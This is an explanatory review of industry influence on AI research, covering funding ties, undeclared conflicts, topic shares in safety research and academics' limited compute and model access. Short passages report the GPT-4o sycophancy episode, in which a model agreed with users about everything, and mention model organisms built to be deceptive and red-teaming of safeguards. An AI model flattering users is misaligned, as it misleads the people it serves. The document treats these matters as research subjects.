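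Industry-funded papers show a tiny bias toward citing recent work. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and just over five for unfunded ones. The difference between industry-funded and publicly funded papers is about seven weeks, which could arise if a slightly larger share of the industry-funded papers were on fast-moving topics.

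### The 84% figure

Counting people shows much higher rates of corporate ties than counting papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) covered all 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It searched their web pages and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei, Uber and OpenAI. Of the 149 faculty members whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received company money.

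The other 118 published too little about their funding to tell. The true share at these universities was therefore between 29%, if none of them had ever had a company grant, and 73%, if all of them had.

Abdalla and Abdalla then widened the definition to any financial relationship at any time, including a doctoral fellowship, an internship or a consulting job. By that definition, 125 of the 148 professors with known records (84%) had a tie. Those 125 are 47% of all 267 professors.

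*The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that 84% of computer science professors "receive at least some industry funding". The post cites no study at that point, but the figure is almost certainly Abdalla and Abdalla's. It omits that the figure comes from four elite universities and that some records were missing. It also omits that the figure counts past funding, so the 84% includes a professor who spent one summer at IBM as a student in 1995 and has had no company money since.

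*The Grey Hoodie Project* also reports that 58% of professors who had published on the ethics of AI, and whose funding records were known, had received direct company funding. The share was the same for AI faculty in general (48 of 83). Companies may well value friendly ethicists, as Abdalla and Abdalla argue with examples from journalists' investigations, but these figures don't show that companies funded ethicists more often than their colleagues.

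Under the wider definition, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some tie. This makes it hard to measure influence by comparing the work of researchers with and without ties, because only one had none.

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues later did a similar exercise for language research, with a broader sample of universities. They picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 ACL conference, 681 people in all. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received company grants or awards. The share was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. Students differed less, with 81% of American students and 65% of European ones having held a company scholarship or internship. Judging by the European faculty, company money is not necessary for a career in the field, though the student figures may mean that Europe is catching up.

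### Sponsorship and control

The Princeton post includes its own count of sponsors, taken from the websites of the 25 top computer science conferences for 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences. The US National Science Foundation was the only frequent sponsor that was not a company. It typically gave $15,000 to $25,000, while top sponsors often gave more than $50,000.

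The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich replied under the post that it contained no evidence that companies actually controlled the research agenda. At the conferences he knew, registration fees covered the core costs, and company money paid for extras the organisers could cut, such as student travel. He also suggested that influence might run the other way, because companies have hired so many professors that academically minded people may be setting the agenda inside them. On many technical questions, such as how to make models more robust or cheaper to run, he thought universities, companies and governments want the same things.

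Dietterich has a good point about the sponsorship data, because a company that pays for a student's flight to a conference has not chosen the student's topic. His suggestion about professors inside companies is harder to assess, because counts of affiliations don't show who influences whom. He made an exception for research on the social effects of AI and on who gains power from it, where he thought universities had to counter the profit motive.

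In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), Färber and Tampakis take a similarly favourable view of companies' contributions, crediting them with enabling breakthroughs such as the prediction of how proteins fold. They observe that there has been little systematic study of whether companies' commercial aims limit AI research.

### Ties that authors do not declare

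All these counts depend on what people choose to make public, and the best evidence on how much they leave out comes from social media research. In the study that found company ties clustered in work on misinformation, Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals for authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding from a company, a job there, or a paper written with one of its employees, if it fell within the journal's own disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

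The study found ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified ties from the articles alone for only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Earlier joint papers were the most common kind of tie, so some of these ties may have involved no money.

The ties were also concentrated among a few authors. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether prominent scientists attract companies or company support makes scientists prominent.

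Even the 49% is probably too low. The team could compare public records with CVs for the academics who had edited the articles. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded one of these editors appeared in published acknowledgements or the companies' award announcements.

The audit is good evidence that counts based on acknowledgements are too low, but it is a poor guide to the size of the undercount in AI. Its figure of 14% for the share of company funding that acknowledgements reveal refers to years of support for a few dozen editors in another field, and a professor who has a Google grant this year does not spend it on every paper she writes. It would therefore be wrong to use that figure to scale up the 9% of AI conference papers that acknowledge company funding to more than 60%.

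There are reasons to expect the same problem in AI. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the ACL does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences, although the same people have to do so when they publish in journals. They suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form. Acknowledgements also tend to omit support other than project grants, such as unrestricted gifts, consulting fees and stock. Money that a company gives to a whole department will not appear in any individual's record, though it may still make the staff cautious.

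*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they reveal, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. It deliberately takes a broad view of conflicts of interest, disclosing that team member Kevin Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025 and that the Stanford institute which houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. The same institute publishes the AI Index, so one of the main sources of statistics on industry's role in AI also has industry partners. Readers of the AI Index would want to know this, though it is no reason to doubt the index's count of publications.

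### Better papers or better-chosen researchers

The strongest evidence in these data in favor of industry research is how often other scientists cite it. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sorted well over 100,000 conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by their authors' employers. Among papers published in 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to be among the most-cited 10% five years later.

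Most of the gap in citations remained after Liang and colleagues accounted for the possibility that company teams were larger or more senior. When they adjusted for team size, the authors' experience and citation records, the year and the branch of AI, the gap shrank by about 30% on a logarithmic scale.

University teams scored higher on novelty, which the study measures by how unusual a paper's combination of references is. A paper that cites both Bayesian statistics and radiology journals scores higher than one that cites two machine learning conferences. In 2020 the median score for university teams was 2.8 times that of company teams, and the advantage remained after the same adjustments. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be what people ordinarily mean by novelty. An unusual mix of references can come from a new idea or from applying a routine method in another field,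 such as radiology.

Joint teams mostly did not combine the strengths of companies and universities. Their papers got many citations but were less novel than those of university teams. Joint papers resembled the work of whichever side led them, meaning the side that supplied both the first and last authors. This is a reason not to treat all industry-affiliated papers as the company's work, since many are collaborations.

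Studies of insularity get opposite results depending on whether they sort papers by employer or by funder. Liang and colleagues found that company teams favoured each other's papers, while university teams cited both groups more evenly. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers were the least insular. Both results can be right, because a professor with a Google grant still works at a university and reads what her colleagues read. Neither study is therefore good evidence about "industry research" in general.

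Liang and colleagues conclude that AI needs both academic and company teams, and their data fit that view. If universities supply most of the unusual ideas and companies most of the widely used results, losing its academics would make the field more conventional even if its citation counts rose. These findings don't establish that working for a company makes a researcher's papers better or less original.

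Suppose a field has ten professors. Two write papers that collect 100 citations each, and the other eight write papers that collect 40 each. If a company funds the two most cited professors and their work doesn't change, an analyst would still find that funded papers get two and a half times as many citations as unfunded ones. The analyst could find the same numbers if the company instead chose two professors at random and its computers helped them do better work. Industrial selection would produce a similar pattern to the first case, except that the company would choose people for their methods rather than their fame.

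Liang and colleagues' adjustments deal with part of this, since they compare authors with similar citation records. But most company researchers trained at universities, where the companies could see how good they were before hiring them, and the adjustments don't account for this. Bosten and Kleinberg propose following individual authors from before they join a company until after. That would remove the effect of any lasting differences between people, but it would still mislead if companies tend to hire researchers whose citations were about to rise anyway.

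## Comparisons of what companies and universities study

The most direct evidence on the research agenda comes from studies that classify papers by topic. For AI safety, the main comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Between January 2020 and March 2025, these institutions published 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability.

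Safety made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities' papers. The study's totals are not fully consistent, and another set would give 20% and 14%, but the companies' share is larger either way. The complaint against companies is therefore about the kind of safety research they do.

### How the comparison works

Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open research database, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from Meta's. A second search, for words such as "bias", "alignment", "privacy" and "testing", kept about half of the papers. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of those and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories:

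- testing and evaluation
- alignment, meaning work to make models behave as people intend
- ethics and bias
- interpretability and transparency, meaning work to explain what models do
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- post-deployment risks, such as products that are addictive or manipulative

Each institution received credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies produced 1,527. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' papers, so any average across the companies mostly reflects Google DeepMind's papers.

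The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, and work in both categories accelerated over the period. Company work on bias declined, leaving the topic almost entirely to academics. Policy and post-deployment risks were a low priority for companies throughout, and companies published very little on the safety of AI agents even as they began to sell such agents.

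This pattern depends partly on how the categories are defined. Each paper could have only one category, and the scheme counts all alignment work as pre-deployment research. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, were classified as alignment, although sycophancy mainly affects people who use the product. Testing research can also concern deployment. Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine the testing papers more closely, and the models classified 15 to 35% of them as dealing substantively with deployment, with little difference between companies and universities.

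### Harms to people who use AI

To find research on harms in use, Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for eight high-risk areas. It found 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of each group's generative AI research. Dividing the count for each area by the group's total output shows where the two groups differ:

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
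|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published far less than universities on medicine and misinformation, and somewhat less on finance. They published twice as much as universities on accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors. This fits the expectation that companies will study the faults their customers notice. In the other four areas, the two groups published similar amounts, and the counts are too small to say more. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

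The companies published 67 papers in these areas in just over five years. They would have published about 93 if they had matched the universities' overall rate. Neither group published much, which is more striking than the difference between them.

The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including ones on translation or faster training that have nothing to do with safety. The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), misreads it as a share of safety research and claims that 96% of the companies' safety research stops at pre-deployment concerns. The papers in the table are not all safety research either; only 18% of the finance papers were. The share of company safety research that deals with harms in use is unknown, but the figures for testing papers suggest that it is well above 4%.

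The keywords were also crude. The search for medical papers looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a study of chatbot advice to cancer patients if the abstract mentioned only "patients" and "doctors". It would count any paper whose abstract contained the word "financial". These errors affect both groups, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage.

A peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers, so it doesn't cover the period after March 2025. Two newer studies of the whole field are the best sources for that period, but neither separates companies from universities.

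Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers from 2022 to 2025 on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a machine. They also searched the technical documents that seven developers published with their models. These documents neglected the same topics but had covered discrimination and hate speech from the start. A company may therefore check its products for bias and report the results without publishing a research paper on bias. The comparison by Strauss and colleagues would miss this work.

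In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics, which was at 6.0% in 2025. Only 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers, and 1.1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements.

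The contrast between safety and ethics comes partly from the definitions. Silva defined safety narrowly, to cover the alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems, and generally put discrimination under ethics. But the shortage of evidence from real use is too large for the definitions alone to explain. University researchers write or co-write most papers at conferences like these, so they too tend to study models in isolation.

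The origin of the habit is less clear. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics have followed the companies' priorities, but they also offer explanations that do not require company influence, such as that some harms are easier to study. A researcher can test for slurs by reading a model's output, while a study of deskilling has to follow people for months. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perceptions.

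Another obstacle, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), is that companies and non-profits lack the formal ethics review that universities use for research on human subjects, which impedes such research. The paper is based on interviews with experts on AI safety and ethics.

### Safety research at three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) breaks down company safety research in more detail. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and includes only technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

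The largest category, with 31 papers, was better ways to train models with human feedback. Another 19 papers were on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand. Ten were on robustness to unusual inputs, and nine tested models for dangerous capabilities. The other 11 covered power-seeking, honesty, removing dangerous knowledge from models, designs that are safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. No papers covered the risks of several AI systems interacting, or control, meaning ways to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

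Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company that cared only about sales would still pay for it. The researchers expected companies' incentives to remain weak for work on model organisms, interacting systems and safe-by-design methods, and thought this work might progress slowly without outside money or effort.

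Other researchers appear not to have filled these gaps, at least at the major conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 that Silva counted, 19 were on interacting systems, three on model organisms and two on control. The true totals are probably higher, since much of the safety community works outside academia and does not depend on conferences.

The map by Delaney and colleagues left out research on deployed systems from the start, so it is not evidence that companies neglect the harms of systems in use, although it is sometimes useful to the companies' critics. Because it covers only 80 papers, a few omissions also matter. The first version missed some relevant papers because of a coding error, which the team corrected in September 2024.

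Because companies don't publish all their research, the published shares may overstate how much of their effort goes into interpretability. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some research on attacks could teach people how to defeat a model's safeguards. Companies also withhold results that would help competitors, and researchers sometimes don't take the time to write a paper.

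### Topics and values across AI

Safety is a small part of AI research, and the concern that companies narrow the agenda extends to the rest of the field. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested it on preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, up to August 2020. Software sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics. The team then measured how evenly research was spread across topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two called the Rao-Stirling index:

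*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. The sum runs over all pairs of topics. If half of a field works on recognising images and half on recognising video, and the distance between these topics is 0.2, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the video researchers all moved to legal reasoning, at a distance of 0.8 from image recognition, the index would rise to 0.2.

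On this index and on the measure of evenness, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying in about 2017. The evidence supports stagnation better than the narrowing in the paper's title. In equal-sized samples of papers from 2015 onwards, those with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure.

The difference is weaker when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research was less diverse in 15 of the 18 versions of their analysis, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. The organisations with the least diverse research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, though these estimates are imprecise.

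Those four universities make up two-thirds of the academic sample in the study by Strauss and colleagues, so it may compare companies with the universities that most resemble them. A sample with smaller universities, or more foreign ones, might show a larger gap.

Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialised in language, computer vision, recommendation systems, online advertising and the hardware for large neural networks. Universities did relatively more research on medical imaging, health care, epidemics, and law and ethics. Two studies with different data and methods have now found the gap in medical research, so it is one of the better-supported differences between companies and universities. The gap in ethics has similar support. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), which drew on six million articles, found that companies had a strong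 presence in conventional AI research but a comparatively modest one in research on AI's ethical, social and legal aspects.

A more recent study of institutions, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), describes universities as leaning towards theory, efficiency and robustness, and companies towards applications and deployment. "Deployment" here means getting a technology such as speech recognition to work in a product. A company can do much of this without studying how the product affects its users, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that companies neglect deployment.

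None of this establishes that companies made the field as a whole less diverse. They accounted for less than 20% of participation in AI research, so their own papers could not have reduced its diversity much. To have a larger effect, they would have had to influence other researchers, and Klinger and colleagues say their descriptive analysis cannot show whether this happened. The researchers also concede that some diversity has little value, for example when academics stick with old methods because they lack the skills or computers to use better ones.

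Computer science papers have continued to become more similar in topic since then. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found this convergence in computer science but hardly any change in physics and mathematics, and attributed it to the field's increasing focus on deep learning and generative AI. It did not test for company influence. The paper measured topics by vocabulary, which stock phrases can distort. Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to be converging, but much of the effect disappeared once the researchers removed 105 such phrases.

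In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied why researchers think their work is worth doing, which software that sorts papers by topic cannot show. They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. In each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, they marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable.

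Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. Only 15% explained how the research connected to a social need, and 98% mentioned no possible harm. Over the same decade, the share of these papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%.

Birhane and colleagues report both the papers' values and their company ties for the sample as a whole. They do not compare papers with and without company ties, so their results do not show whether the two are connected. Reviewers in any technical field tend to reward performance and novelty, which could also explain why papers emphasize them. The team deliberately chose highly cited papers because others imitate them. Company papers attract more citations, so this choice raises their share of the sample, and the 55% figure applies to influential papers rather than the whole field.

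*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used software to extend this approach to other parts of computer science. It did not test whether company-funded papers express different values, leaving that question to future work.

### What should count as safety research

Critics such as Strauss and colleagues say companies have redefined "safety" as work on models, which also improves their products, while neglecting users. Defenders of the companies can reply that alignment and testing are important and require access only companies have, and that companies publish results everyone can use.

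Part of this is a disagreement about what counts as safety research. Strauss and colleagues include research on bias, so by their measure a company that drops the topic does less safety research, while by Silva's definition it has only cut its ethics research. Silva took the narrower definition from the companies' safety frameworks, the policies that list which dangerous capabilities require extra safeguards. Most of them cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only Nvidia's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. Silva objects to this definition and used it to show what it leaves out.

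The argument about access holds for some topics but not others. Only a developer can change how its largest model is trained. Interpretability research does not need the largest models, and Delaney and colleagues think it may suit universities particularly well, yet it was the second-largest category of company safety research. Records of how people use AI products are the hardest for outsiders to get, so if companies should do the research that nobody else can, they should do more on the harms that arise when people use these products. Anthropic has shown that such research is possible by building Clio, a tool for studying conversations with its Claude models while protecting users' privacy. Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build on the model.

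Companies can also be closer than academics to how AI is used in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 commercial AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Fifteen ask the user to approve actions during a task, and 16 let the user restrict what the agent may do. Academic research on agent security mostly tries to remove human involvement. The study argues that companies learned from experience that involving humans is more reliable, and that academics should take this seriously. However, this evidence is about products and does not show that the companies published what they had learned.

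OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in the spring of 2025 is relevant to whether published research prevents harm. Anthropic researchers had already published evidence that training on human ratings can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. When OpenAI then updated its GPT-4o model, users complained that it agreed with them about everything. The company later admitted that its deployment checks had not specifically tracked sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

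The AI Disclosures Project blames the competition for market share. It also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks OpenAI made an honest technical mistake, because its culture favours useful answers over keeping users hooked. On either explanation, the case supports the defenders' claim that alignment research can address harms to ordinary users. It also shows that a company can have relevant research and not apply it, which cannot be seen by counting papers.

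Strauss and colleagues also blame the companies' priorities on a belief that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Silva's figures make this unlikely to be the full explanation for the wider field. Control, scheming by models, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, account for 72%. Both people worried about extinction and people who want more reliable chatbots work on these topics.

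Even a perfect classification of papers would not settle whether companies neglect harms in use, because there is no agreed mix of topics to compare the results with. Suppose 5% of safety papers dealt with such harms. Judging whether that is too few would require knowing how serious the harms are, how much existing research explains them, and whether another paper would help.

Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum level of activity that a research topic needs to survive, an idea borrowed from the economics of conservation. This is an easier target than an ideal mix of topics. Eleven of the world's leading AI institutions produced about five papers on copyright in five years, so the question there would be whether enough people study it to train new researchers.

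## Measurements of computing power and access to models

A topic may have few papers because few researchers can study it. After OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, researchers credited much of its success to its contrastive loss, the formula that scored its answers during training. More careful experiments later showed that the formula deserved less credit. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, say this correction took three years and argue that the delay led researchers to settle on an approach too early. They think research would be more diverse if small groups could afford to train models and check such claims themselves.

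### The company share of chips, models and spending

Companies own most AI compute, though the exact share depends on what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may have been larger, because companies are less likely to publish details of their machines.

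The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, using each chip's top speed to convert it into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list because they own very little hardware and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates who uses the compute. It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million for the same time, so the five developers, at 6.1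 million combined, used a little over a third of it. Cloud companies rent some of the rest to other customers, which can include universities that can afford it.

Companies' share of notable models is higher still. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. The count relies on a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical importance and high citation rates. These criteria favour large models, so the count is a poor guide to how many useful small models universities produce.

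Training costs are harder to estimate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest models or on how much data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did report in late 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip most AI research uses), which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes earlier experiments, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

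OpenAI's total budget gives a better idea of what it costs to compete. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. About half of its 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to running its products. This implies that research and training used about $8 billion worth of compute that year.

### Countries and companies

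The concentration of AI in a few countries is a separate problem. Stanford HAI's report counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The Stanford HAI website gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, which is nearly the same ratio. The United States also has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, although this count does not account for their size. One manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips.

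A country's total computing power does not measure how much its university researchers can use. The United States has the most data centres, but that does not help a professor in Ohio whose department owns four GPUs. Another government could catch up with the United States by subsidising its own companies without giving its universities any more computing power. China may have a smaller divide between companies and public research than the United States. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese research organisations, with generous state support, had built a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry.

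### What academics could afford in 2024

The phrase "compute divide" goes back at least to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After neural networks took off in 2012, large companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences. Less prestigious universities fell behind the companies. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to access to compute, so the divide also exists within academia.

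Among 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories' share of these models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, groups with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups.

To find out whether compute affected the choice of topic, researchers searched about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a branch's papers that came from purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. Academics may have left topics whose computing they could no longer afford. But companies may also have moved into commercially promising topics, such as translation,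 and brought more computing power to them, which would lower the academics' share even if no academics changed topic.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and most said they would have run more computationally demanding experiments if they had had the hardware. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond.

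Suppose one of these researchers gets four A100s, the data-centre chip that came before the H100, for a week. She wants to train Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. The original training run used 64 GPUs for three days.

Her allocation: 4 GPUs × 7 days = 28 GPU-days

The original run: 64 GPUs × 3 days = 192 GPU-days

She has about a seventh of what she needs. Khandelwal and colleagues then tested nearly 3,000 combinations of hardware, model and efficiency methods, and found that four A100s could do the job in 18 days:

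The efficient run: 4 GPUs × 18 days = 72 GPU-days

This is still more than two and a half times her allocation, but a patient researcher could manage it. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four chips, or 680 GPU-days. To learn whether a change to the training data matters, she would need to train the model at least twice, with and without the change, which would take almost a year. The team estimated these times by timing a few steps of training and multiplying.

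Hardware has improved since the survey. Four H100s would train Pythia-1B in eight days, but only 10% of the respondents had access to any H100s. Over roughly the same period, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold. A researcher who replaced four A100s with four H100s could therefore run experiments she couldn't before, yet still fall much further behind OpenAI in compute.

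### What different questions require

Compute is only one of the things a study may need. Research questions about AI models can be sorted by the access they require:

| What the study needs | Example of a question | Who can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs, such as papers, test scores and model documentation | Do developers report checking their models for harm to users' mental health? | Anyone |
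| Paid access to a running model | Does a chatbot give worse medical advice to people who spell badly? | Anyone who can pay, within the company's terms and until it withdraws the model |
| Downloadable weights | Which parts of a model produce its false answers? | For small open models, anyone with a few GPUs; for the largest, a group with a cluster; for closed models, the developer |
| Training runs | Does removing some texts from the training data remove a dangerous skill? | For small models, many universities; for models as large as the leading products, a few large developers |
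| Usage logs | Do people who use a chatbot every day come to depend on it? | The developer, and anyone with whom it shares the logs |

A university with a thousand more GPUs could do more of the studies that need weights or training runs, but it would still lack usage logs. It could ask volunteers to share their conversations, but they may not be typical users. More compute would therefore do little for research on harms in everyday use, a topic that Strauss and colleagues found very neglected.

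Researchers who lack access to a model often study a smaller or more open one instead, which works when the result carries over. An experiment on Pythia-1B can show that a training method causes a certain fault, but it can't establish whether a model hundreds of times larger has the same fault. When a behaviour appears only in the most capable models, outsiders have to study it by sending questions to those models.

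### Terms of service and free credits

Paid access comes with rules about what users may do. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, but a researcher has to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for such work. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed the company's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities.

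Under a safe harbour, anybody who wanted a chatbot's help with a crime could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance. If a company did its own vetting, it could let in only the people it liked. A safe harbour would make testing a closed model less risky, but it wouldn't give researchers any access they don't already have, such as access to the model's weights.

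Several companies also give away access through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that matches researchers with computers and software from public bodies and companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what was available in January 2026. Microsoft and IBM were offering cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were offering use of their models. The offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google's cloud businesses were paused. A researcher who needed one of those platforms for a follow-up study would have had to wait or pay.

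Paying for cloud computing is often unrealistic. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that in 2024 a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Of their respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A laboratory that builds its software around a year of free credits may therefore be unable to continue when they run out. Relying on credits could also affect which models researchers use, since Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging company credits were somewhat less likely to use open-weight models.

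The companies also have a role in NAIRR's allocation process. Independent reviewers choose the proposals, and then a committee with a representative from every provider matches them to resources. Applicants who want only government computers can ask to have their proposals hidden from the companies, but teams that want free use of a company's model cannot. There is no evidence here that a company has blocked a project, but a researcher planning a critical study of a model might not want its developer to read the proposal first.

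### Open-weight models and cheaper training

The best argument that outsiders can still do important research is that open-weight models are now nearly as good as closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models had been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026 on Epoch's index of general capabilities. That gap is comparable to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For most questions about how language models work in general, a model that is four months behind is as good as the newest one. Outsiders can also keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely, which makes their work easier to repeat.

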